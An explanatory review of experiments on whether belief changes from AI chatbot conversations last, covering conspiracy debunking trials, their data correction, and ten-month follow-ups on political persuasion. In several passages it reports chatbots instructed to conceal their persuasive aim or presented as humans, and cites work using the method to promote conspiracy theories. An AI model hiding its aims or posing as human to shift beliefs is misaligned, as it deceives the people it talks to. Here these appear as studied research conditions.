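# Whether belief changes produced by AI dialogue last, and whether people later stand by them

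## How AI persuasion experiments work and what they can show

In AI persuasion experiments, researchers test whether a conversation with a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, changes what a person believes. They pay people to chat with the model for a few minutes, record how strongly they believe a statement before and after, and sometimes ask again weeks or months later. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes what is probably the largest such study, with more than 42,000 participants in the UK. Attitudes moved by around 10 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon sees good uses for this, such as drawing people away from harmful conspiracy theories, and bad ones, such as steering votes or running scams. In either case, it matters whether the change lasts and whether the person would stand by it.

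A hypothetical participant rates her confidence in a conspiracy theory at 80 out of 100. She then spends eight minutes chatting with a chatbot that argues against the theory, and lowers her rating to 60. Two months later, she answers the same question in a new survey and gives 60 again. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported average changes fairly close to these after conversations with GPT-4 Turbo.

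Her three answers alone establish very little. She might have said 60 the second time without any chatbot, because her first answer happened to be a little high or because she had grown tired of the theory. At two months she may have remembered her last answer and repeated it. She also still leans towards believing the theory at 60, since 50 on this scale means "uncertain". Even if the conversation did lower her belief, her answers don't show whether she would approve of how it happened, or whether worse arguments, put just as fluently, would have lowered it as much. A well-run experiment can settle most of the doubts about whether the conversation caused the change, but it is much less able to answer these last two questions.

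### The steps of a trial

A trial begins by asking participants to rate a belief or attitude. In political trials, the researchers write the statements in advance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used ten British policy stances and averaged three 0–100 items to measure each person's attitude. Conspiracy trials start from the participant's own words. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants described a theory they found credible and gave their reasons. A language model condensed each answer into a single statement, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true. That statement expresses the focal belief, which is the belief the conversation is about. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50 because they had no belief to debunk.

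Next, a computer randomly assigns each participant to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation. In the persuasive conversation, a model is instructed to change the participant's mind. If the aim is to argue someone out of a false or unsupported belief, the conversation is called a debunking dialogue. Control participants also chat with a model, about something irrelevant. In *Just the Facts*, they discussed cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. The researchers used three topics so that the result would not depend on one unusual topic.

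The control group does the same kind of typing, answers the rating question the same number of times and is exposed to the same news. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any later difference in their answers is therefore the effect of the conversation plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political researchers, explains.

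Both groups then rate the statement again. In trials with a follow-up, the researchers invite both groups back days or months later for one more rating, called the recontact. The control group has to come back too because its ratings can also change over time. If the debunked group averages 65 after ten months but the control group has drifted down to 67, the estimated lasting effect is only 2 points.

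### Effects in points and in standard deviations

The persuasive effect is the average difference in the belief rating between people who had the persuasive conversation and people who had a control conversation. Suppose 100 people talk with the persuasive chatbot and their average falls from 80 to 65, while 100 control participants go from 80 to 78. Two of the 15 points in the persuasive group would have gone anyway, so:

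persuasive effect = (80 − 65) − (80 − 78) = 13 points

Published analyses usually estimate this figure with a regression that predicts each person's second rating from their group and first rating. The regression corrects for small chance differences between the groups at the start, but still estimates the same quantity.

Some trials have no group that goes without AI persuasion, so there is no baseline change to subtract. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave all 1,500 of their British participants the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what they told people about it. Their "control" group received no disclosure but still used the chatbot, so its 12.6-point shift is only a before-and-after change.

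Researchers often express effects in percentage points, meaning steps on the 0–100 scale. A fall from 80 to 60 is 20 percentage points, but 25 per cent of the starting value. The GPT-4 study's well-known reduction of about 20 per cent is a share of the starting belief. An average effect of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that a quarter of them moved 52 points and the rest not at all, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Costello and colleagues therefore also counted how many people crossed the midpoint in their 2026 trial. Of those who began above 50, 23 per cent ended below it after the debunking dialogue, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group.

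The other common unit is Cohen's *d*, which is the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 20, the invented effect above gives *d* = 13/20 = 0.65. Researchers can use *d* to compare studies that used different scales, but it also depends on how varied the participants were. In the 2026 conspiracy trial, everyone had to start in the upper half of the scale, so the first ratings had a standard deviation of only about 15, and a difference of about 13 points gave *d* = 0.88. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not select people by their starting attitude, and they reported a difference of 6.77 points as *d* = 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. With that spread, 13 points would have been a *d* of just under 0.5, so points are the safer unit for comparing trials that share the 0–100 scale.

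### Why a later rating can mislead

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but attrition, the loss of participants along the way, can undo this. If the people whom the chatbot irritated also ignore the second invitation, those who return from the persuasive group are the ones on whom it worked best, and their average overstates the effect. Losses at recontact can be large. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, up to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the roughly 4,050 people in the three attitude studies answered.

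Researchers usually check whether the groups lost participants at different rates. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice chatbots, about 29 per cent of those who passed the first attention check were missing from the final analysis. The test for a difference between conditions gave *p* = 0.064, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, which the paper reports as no evidence of a difference. This is fairly weak evidence that the rates were similar. Even equal rates would not rule out bias, since one group may lose more stubborn people than the other.

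A stricter check is to make pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out. In the 2026 conspiracy trial, 5.1 per cent of the debunking group and 2.4 per cent of the control group left before the second rating. When Costello and colleagues assumed that these people's beliefs had not changed, the effect fell from about 13 points to 12.5. With so few people missing, the assumption could hardly have changed the result. If a third of each group missed a later follow-up, the same assumption would cut the effect measured among those who returned by a third. Researchers can also compute bounds by dropping the most favourable answers from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept the same share. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for their follow-up and found that AI was still more persuasive than humans.

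Another worry is that participants distort the results by trying to please the experimenter and confirm the hypothesis, which is called a demand effect. The psychologist Martin Orne raised this concern about laboratory studies in 1962. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from recent tests that the impact of these effects is likely limited. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no difference to the results. Even paying participants to answer as expected had no consistent effect.

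Participants in chatbot experiments may report a change of belief to oblige the researchers. In an ordinary survey experiment, people see one version of a text and have to guess what the researchers are after. The aim is much more obvious to someone who rates a belief, hears it argued against for eight minutes and then rates it again. In two trials, researchers told some participants about the chatbot's aim. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds moved 9.1 points, against 10.9 for those who did not. That gap is well within chance, although the trial could only have detected a gap of six or seven points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group the chatbot's persuasive aim and its actual instructions, including the instruction to conceal that aim, and the shift fell by half, to 6.3 points. Obliging participants should have moved further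 once they knew the chatbot's aim, but in neither trial did they. This evidence is limited because the chatbot's aim is not the researchers' hypothesis. An obliging person who has just read a chatbot's secret instructions may well suppose that the researchers hope to see some resistance.

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives demand as one possible reason why effects fade: people feel pressure to please right after the treatment, and that pressure later goes away. The rival explanation is that they forget what they read. If demand is the reason, an effect that survives for months is unlikely to come from a wish to please, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue about their own follow-up. But pressure to be consistent can make an effect seem to last. Mummolo and Peterson mention a 2012 study in which James Druckman and Thomas Leeper asked the key question only in the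 final survey, because people who have already answered it may feel that they ought to keep their opinions stable. If a debunked participant remembers saying 60 and a control participant remembers saying 80, both could repeat their answers and preserve the difference between the groups without having thought about the matter since. That is a real possibility after ten days, but few people will remember their earlier answer after ten months.

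Regression to the mean can lower ratings without any motive on the participant's part. People's answers vary, so someone whose confidence hovers around 70 will say 78 on one day and 62 on another. Conspiracy trials admit only people with high ratings, so they catch a disproportionate number of them on a high day, and the next rating will on average be lower even if nothing has happened in between. A control group shows how large this drift is, because its members passed the same entry rule and will drift just as much. In the 2026 trial, the control group's average fell by 1.4 points and the debunking group's by 14.6, so drift can explain only a small part of the change. When a single person's rating falls from 80 to 60, nobody can tell how much of the fall is drift.

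### What was known about persuasion before chatbots

Researchers had reason to expect any effect to fade quickly. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), writing about partisan media in *Dynamic Persuasion*, say academics and pundits generally accept that the effect of a single exposure decays fast. Alan Gerber and colleagues found such a decay in a field experiment on television advertising in Texas, published in 2011. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the advertisements raised Governor Rick Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when they aired. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

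Some persuasion effects fade more slowly. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that reading one opinion piece moved people by about half a point on a 7-point scale, or some 8 points out of 100, and that the change persisted for at least a month. The exception that researchers cite most is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser holds a long, non-judgmental conversation with a voter on the doorstep. Costello and colleagues call the resulting attitude change "unusually durable", citing work by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman from 2020. It is less clear why the change lasts. Respectful listening is an obvious possible reason, but Hackenburg and colleagues point to a recent experiment in which adding skilled non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Given these earlier findings, an effect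 that lasted two months after one short chat with a machine was surprising but had some precedent.

### Lasting, standing by it, and whose doing it was

If a trial has passed all these checks and the 60 at two months reflects a real effect of the conversation, the trial has shown persistence, meaning that the change is still present at recontact, for whatever reason. Retention measures persistence as the share of the immediate effect that remains.

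Whether the woman in the example stands by her new view is a separate question, and it can mean two things. She may endorse the belief, affirming it as true or justified when someone asks, even if she has no idea how she came by it. Or she may endorse the process, approving of how she changed after learning how the chatbot worked and what its instructions were. A person can easily do one without the other. The participants Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed the instructions to still shifted by 6.3 points on average, but they rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale than other participants did.

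Whether the change was the participant's own doing is a separate question. In reflection, the change comes from the person's own assessment of the reasons, and worse reasons would have led to a different result. In shaping, the change follows the persuader's aim and would have happened whether or not the reasons were good. Simon makes a related distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. But his distinction concerns what the persuader does, and a listener may not weigh the reasons even when the persuader is honest. The standard trial compares a persuasive conversation with an irrelevant one, never good reasons with bad ones, so a rating of 60 is equally consistent with reflection and shaping, whether it is measured after two months or ten.

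## Conspiracy beliefs after dialogues with GPT-4 and later models

Most trials of AI dialogue against conspiracy beliefs follow the design that Costello and colleagues developed for their GPT-4 experiments in early 2024. Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they serve, such as a wish for control or to feel unique, and had inferred that facts would do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the facts had been too general. Two people who think the US government let the September 11 attacks happen may have quite different reasons, and a standard rebuttal can fail to address either person's reasons, while a language model can respond to whatever reasons a person gives.

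### The two GPT-4 experiments

Study 1, run in January 2024, analyzed data from 774 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, received each person's confidence rating and their own account of the theory and the evidence for it as the opening message, so it could address that evidence in its first reply. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. The researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI, although earlier work had typically found people less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from AI.

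The debunking dialogue lowered confidence in the focal belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Relative to its starting level, confidence fell by 21.4 per cent in the debunked group and 1 per cent in the control group.

Study 2 took place in February and March, and its analysis included 1,553 people. In Study 1, participants had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, and the researchers worried that the list had influenced which theories people named. For Study 2, they dropped the list, asked about conspiracy theories less directly, and blocked pasting to prevent participants from using a chatbot to write their answers. The effect was smaller than in Study 1, at 12.3 points, with an interval from 10.1 to 14.7.

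In Study 1, 27.4 per cent of the debunked participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, against 2.4 per cent of the control group. The other debunked participants, nearly three quarters, still rated their theory at 50 or higher, so the conversation at most made them less sure. The debunked group's average rating fell by 21 per cent, from about 84 to about 66, which lies between "uncertain" and "probably true".

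The dialogue had the smallest effect on participants who gave their theory the highest possible rating for personal importance. The estimated effect for them was 5.8 points, with an interval that reached almost to zero. Beliefs changed more among people with more trust in AI and in institutions. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, point out that the most common topic was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which probably matters little to most people's lives today. But theories about fraud in the 2020 election and about COVID-19 were much more relevant to people's lives, and the effects for those were still 10.6 and 11.8 points.

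A few participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The model was instructed to argue against these too. Confidence in them rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the interval ran from −39 to 52 because fewer than 20 people in Study 2 had named one. Comparing all the theories by plausibility, as rated by GPT-4 Turbo, is a little more informative. The effect was 16.3 points for the least plausible theories and 5.5 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero, for a group that mixed true statements with fairly innocuous theories. This is roughly what one would expect if people were weighing the arguments, but also if the model simply produced weaker arguments against claims that are partly true. The experiments can't separate these explanations because they didn't randomly vary the quality of the arguments.

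### Ten days and two months later

The researchers recontacted only the participants in Study 1, of whom 631 responded after ten days and 529 after two months. In the debunked group, average confidence had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. At two months the change was 0.03 points (interval −2.24 to 2.31). Even a rebound of 2.31 points would leave about 86 per cent of a 16.8-point effect, provided that the control group's confidence did not change.

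For the ten-day result, the manuscript gives a change of 0.63 points and an interval from −2.72 to 1.46. The middle of that interval is −0.63, so either the estimate or the interval has the wrong sign. The change is tiny and not statistically significant in either case, but a reader cannot tell whether confidence rose or fell.

Attrition is a more serious problem, as about 32 per cent of the debunked group and 31 per cent of the control group missed the two-month survey. The researchers found that debunked participants who returned had started with about the same beliefs as those who did not, but the conversation could still have worked less well on those who stayed away. The researchers also made the pessimistic assumption that the 14 per cent who did not complete the follow-up had returned to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. However, 14 per cent is close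 to the loss at ten days and less than half the loss at two months. If everyone who missed the two-month survey had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be about 11.4 points, compared with 16.8 among those who returned.

### Beliefs that nobody had discussed

The Study 1 questionnaire included 15 well-known conspiracy theories, including ones about the moon landings, Princess Diana's death and Area 51. Participants rated them again after the conversation and at both recontacts. The researchers excluded any theory that matched a participant's focal belief. Average belief in the others fell by 3.05 points in the debunked group and, for no obvious reason, rose by 1.64 points in the control group. After two months, the debunked group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

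These averages include many theories that the participants had never believed, so there was little room for them to fall. When the researchers counted only theories that a person had originally rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.39 points after debunking and by 3.32 points after a control conversation. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, since this analysis again picks out high first ratings. That leaves a spillover effect of about 6.1 points. At two months the difference between the groups was 5.3 points, so

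retention ≈ 5.34 / (9.39 − 3.32) ≈ 88 per cent

This is only approximate, because the first difference includes people who later dropped out.

The spillover makes it less likely that the changes lasted only because participants remembered their ratings and repeated them out of consistency. Someone might do that with a single rating, but probably not with 15 after two months. It is less clear what kind of change the spillover reflects. Someone who has just seen one theory discredited may examine other theories more carefully, or may simply become warier of anything that sounds like a conspiracy. The questionnaire also included three true conspiracies, so the researchers could test whether people had become more discerning. If they had, the gap between their belief in the true and the false theories should have widened. It widened by 1.46 points relative to the control group, but the result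 narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

In Study 2, after a debunking dialogue, people were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory was low to begin with and did not change significantly. The researchers also tried to measure an actual decision by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory, which the participant could sign. Other people later judged that only about half of these petitions opposed the theory. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, got a petition for more government transparency about aliens. The researchers discarded the measure, so the evidence on behaviour consists of intentions that participants stated minutes after the conversation.

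### What the model's instruction asked for

In the debunking condition, GPT-4 Turbo received an instruction only a few sentences long. Its goal was to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" in the theory they had described. The instruction included the person's confidence rating, and the model was told to use simple language and base its case on the person's own reasoning. One sentence called for a conversation that "allows individuals to reflect on, and change, their beliefs".

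The instruction thus calls for both persuasion and reflection, on the assumption that they lead to the same result. That may well be true when the theory is false, since an honest look at the evidence ought to lower a person's confidence in it. But it means that success is measured only by a lower rating, so participants who gave way count as successes along with those who thought hard. Some participants volunteered their approval of the conversation. One wrote that this was the first time a response had made "real, logical, sense", although the rest of the message leaves it unclear what the writer had concluded about the Illuminati.

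The researchers did not instruct the model to be truthful. They hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 claims as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no political bias in any of them. The sample is small compared with the well over a thousand debunking dialogues, and checking individual claims cannot show what the model left out. Still, it is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo mostly persuaded people with facts. The accuracy came from the model rather than the method, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later used to persuade people of conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

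### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026, *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern about the article. Journals use these notices to alert readers to possible problems while they look into them. According to Phelan in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had learned that some of the article's figures were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the published analysis code and the manuscript applied different screening criteria, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating this when it published the notice.

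The notice came four months after the article won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello declined to give details during the evaluation but said that none of the findings or conclusions would change. He had at first been suspicious of the results himself. Carnegie Mellon University, where he works, reports that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, so they re-checked all the data. Either that check missed the faults or they were introduced afterwards.

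On 29 September 2026, the researchers added a corrected version to the public archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The screened samples are now 748 people in Study 1, down from 774 in the manuscript, and 1,346 in Study 2, down from 1,553. These are drops of about 3 per cent and 13 per cent. Of the remaining 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The manuscript's original numbers were not quite consistent, since its two samples add up to 2,327 but the number of believers given in its abstract is 2,190.

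In the abstract that accompanies the corrected data, Costello and colleagues still put the reduction at about 20 per cent and say that it remained after two months. The more precise numbers, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points and the follow-up intervals, come from the original manuscript, which predates the correction. The researchers have prepared corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, so they evidently expect a formal correction of the article.

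The screening fault is probably less damaging than the spliced rows. Participants gave the answers that decided whether they qualified before the computer assigned them to a group, so wrongly including or excluding people should not favour either group. Spliced rows could distort a comparison in any direction, so readers have to rely on the corrected analysis to address them. Other researchers' work supports the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Ballot and colleagues, at universities in the Netherlands and Germany, also found a clear but smaller effect. They measured belief only directly before and after the conversation, however, so their trial cannot confirm that the effect lasts. The two-month result depends heavily on the 529 people who came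 back in Study 1.

### What in the conversation lowers belief

Besides presenting evidence, GPT-4 is polite and patient, writes at length, and may strike people as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested eight versions of the debunking dialogue with 1,297 participants to find out which features matter. In some versions, the researchers told participants the AI's aim in advance or invited them to debate the AI. In others, they had the model keep its replies concise, or offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief fell in all of these versions. The researchers found no effect only when the model had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

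This makes the version without evidence a stricter control than a chat about cats and dogs. Participants rated the same belief before and after talking with a model that was plainly trying to argue them out of it. If people lowered their ratings to please the researchers, or because the model was polite and attentive, they should have done so here too. The groups averaged at most about 160 people each, so an effect of a few points could have gone undetected, but one near the usual size would have been hard to miss.

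Evidence is therefore what changes people's beliefs, at least when a model sets out to persuade. But the experiment can't show whether people weigh the arguments or are merely impressed by a long list of names and dates, because removing the evidence would leave both kinds of reader unmoved. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a version with plentiful but poor evidence. They did find that only reasoning-based tactics statistically accounted for the change in belief, and that participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational approach. Both findings are weak evidence of reflection, since the first is a correlation within conversations and people are not always right about what persuaded them. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, also changed their beliefs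 more.

AI dialogue may also weaken conspiracy beliefs without supplying facts. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that prompts conspiracy believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theory. Those who talked to it held their beliefs with less conviction afterwards. This need not contradict the null result in *Just the Facts*, where the model pushed a conclusion without giving reasons, which is very different from asking people to look for weak points in their own beliefs.

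#### Whether it matters that the debunker is an AI

People might accept corrections from a chatbot because they think a machine has no agenda, or because they aren't embarrassed to admit a mistake to it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested these explanations with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 Turbo. All 955 participants had a two-round debunking dialogue. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert", and varied how human the model sounded. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. In the expert condition, 45 per cent of participants wrote comments that showed they took the expert for a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

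Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points in this trial. Among participants who held other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims, confidence fell by only 5 points. Nobody had a control conversation, so these are before-and-after changes. In the GPT-4 experiments, confidence in the control groups fell by about one to two and a half points. A similar drift here would explain little of the 10-point drop but could explain a good part of the 5-point drop.

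Ballot and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the label. They recruited 876 people in the US and the UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, of whom 554 remained after screening. Two groups discussed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was labelled as an AI for one group and as a human for the other. A control group talked to the model about the fire department. The researchers expected the AI label to help because health is a sensitive subject. However, compared with the control conversation, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.9 points more with the AI label and 13.8 points more with the human label. In the AI-label group, 12 per cent of participants ended with belief below the midpoint. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

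The larger effect of the human label may be partly an artefact. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a person, but applied no such filter to the AI-label group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible. But Boissin and colleagues still found no difference after removing their own doubters, so the filter may not be the whole explanation. The two trials also differed in topic, date and the human role they invented. Ballot and colleagues used a communication student, a journalist and a trainee social worker instead of an expert. They also suspect that people had become warier of chatbots by the time of their trial. In both trials, the dialogue worked at least as well when people believed that a human was writing, so its effect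 does not depend on a special trust in machines.

### Antisemitic theories and election denial

Antisemitic theories and claims of election fraud are harder cases than Kennedy's assassination, because they are tied to hostility towards a group or loyalty to a party. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a trial with 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported and published the trial. Some participants had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, and the others were in one of two control conditions. The debunking dialogue substantially reduced belief compared with both controls, and ADL describes the reduction as durable.

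The trial also measured attitudes towards Jews, and the dialogue made them more favourable among participants who had started out with an unfavourable view. ADL takes this as a sign that correcting factual errors can reduce prejudice. Because a person can give up a false claim about a group and still dislike the group, this spillover is more surprising than the one in Study 1, where people who had begun to doubt one conspiracy theory also doubted others.

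*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 presidential election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. The experiments compared two kinds of debunking dialogue, one with information tailored to the person's specific claim and one with arguments tailored to the person's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than a control dialogue did, and more than a plain statement that the claim was incorrect. The plain statement made the researchers' view just as clear. A wish to give the approved answer would therefore have lowered confidence in that group too, so it can't fully explain the dialogues' larger effect.

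The two kinds of dialogue did about equally well, but the model fact-checked people's claims in both, so the result doesn't show that appeals to values work as well as facts. Hopkins and colleagues also found that the strongest deniers moved the most, which they call promising. This may partly reflect how change was measured, since people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down, and regression to the mean lowers the highest ratings most. In the GPT-4 experiments, the people for whom a theory mattered most moved the least, though a theory's importance to someone is not the same as their confidence in it.

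*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a further trial of the method, on theories that had emerged only days earlier, after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024.

Most of these trials recruited paid participants from commercial survey panels. Costello and colleagues think it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Their chatbot, DebunkBot, has moved from GPT-4 to Google's Gemini, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that some teachers use it for lessons in critical thinking. These classes have no control group and may include few believers, so they provide little evidence of how well the newer model works on people like those in the trials.

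## What persistence means and how quickly effects fade

Two months after a debunking dialogue with GPT-4, conspiracy believers were on average about as doubtful as when the conversation ended. Follow-ups on political attitudes have found much faster losses. Retention puts such results on one scale, as the share of the immediate effect that is still there later:

retention = persuasive effect at recontact ÷ persuasive effect straight after the conversation

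The initial and later effects are each a difference between the persuaded group and the control group, and both must be calculated from the people who returned. Suppose a conversation moves 1,000 people by 10 points on average, but only the 500 who liked it answer the later survey. It had moved those 500 by 14 points. If the effect among them is now 7 points, they have kept half of it. Dividing 7 by the full sample's 10 would give 70 per cent, which is wrong for the people who returned and a guess for everyone else. If the people who were moved least are the most likely to return, the same mistake makes retention look too low.

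Even a correct ratio describes only the returners, and the people who stayed away may have slid back sooner.

### Ten months after a political conversation

The longest follow-up so far comes from four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Hackenburg and colleagues ran them between October 2025 and May 2026 to find out whether AI could out-persuade skilled people. The experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

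In the three attitude studies, participants rated a British policy stance. A computer then matched them for a live conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control condition, ChatGPT-4o, which discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the software blocked copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI text. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by providing information.

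The AI first competed against 132 ordinary survey workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the ten stances they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat the survey workers by 8.2 points, the tournament performers by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. In Study 2, 43 debaters returned after training with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, and they still trailed by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. In Study 3, the AI beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

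In Study 4, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or a control model, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Participants from the attitude studies rated each stance they had discussed once more, a median of ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4:

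retention (AI) = 1.9 ÷ 12.9 ≈ 15 per cent

retention (humans) = 0.4 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 5 per cent

Hackenburg and colleagues report 14 per cent for AI, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. The 12.9 and 7.3 points are immediate effects in the same conversations that people later re-rated, so the ratios compare the same set of conversations at both times.

The ratios are very imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or roughly 3 to 26 per cent of the original. For human persuaders it runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, which is consistent with no remaining effect or with as much as 26 per cent of the original. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), but the data don't show that a larger share of its effect lasts. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. The median also hides a difference in timing, since the canvasser study took place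 only about five months before the recontact.

Participants in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months later and again decided how much to give. Neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect was still detectable, and the AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0). This result is consistent with giving having faded at the same rate as attitudes, which would have left a lead of about 2 pence, so it doesn't show that behaviour reverts faster than attitudes. It rules out only a lasting lead of more than about a third of the original.

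### Fast at first, then slow

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and measured how much of the effect remained after one month. It is evidently the study with more than 42,000 participants that Simon describes. The follow-up covered people who had talked to GPT-4o in the first of three experiments and answered both surveys. That experiment included two conversations. After a month, 36 per cent of the effect remained for one and 42 per cent for the other. GPT-4o had moved people by about 9 points, so a little over 3 points were left.

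The simplest model of forgetting is steady exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size every month. If 36 to 42 per cent survives one month, then after ten months the model predicts

0.36¹⁰ ≈ 0.00004 and 0.42¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

or between 0.004 and 0.02 per cent. Of an effect of 12.9 points, that would leave about two thousandths of a point at most. Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points. Working backwards gives the same mismatch. With steady decay, an effect that stands at 15 per cent after ten months should have stood at 83 per cent after one. Even at the bottom of the interval, with 3 per cent left, the figure for the first month would be 70 per cent, far above what the *Levers* follow-up found.

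So the effect must fade much faster early on than later. It may have a large temporary part and a small lasting part. If 15 per cent of the effect is permanent, the rest would have to halve about every 17 days to match the one-month figure. Alternatively, none of it may be permanent, and the decay may just keep slowing down. The curve (1 + *t*)^(−1.36), with *t* in months, never levels off. It gives 39 per cent after one month and 4 per cent after ten, which is low but still inside the interval. Measurements at two points in time can't distinguish these possibilities, and a further recontact after two years would help more than a larger sample at ten months.

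The two points also come from different studies. The *Levers* follow-up tested GPT-4o with instructions to follow one of eight persuasion strategies, while the later experiments used newer models and only the information strategy. One of the two *Levers* conversations covered ten stances from opinion polls and the other covered a much broader set, whereas debaters chose the stances for the later experiments because they were easy to argue. The later conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of 9 in *Levers*. These differences could easily explain retention of 40 per cent in one study and 60 per cent in another, but they could hardly explain the gap between a few thousandths of a per cent and 15 per cent.

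### Two ways to estimate what is left

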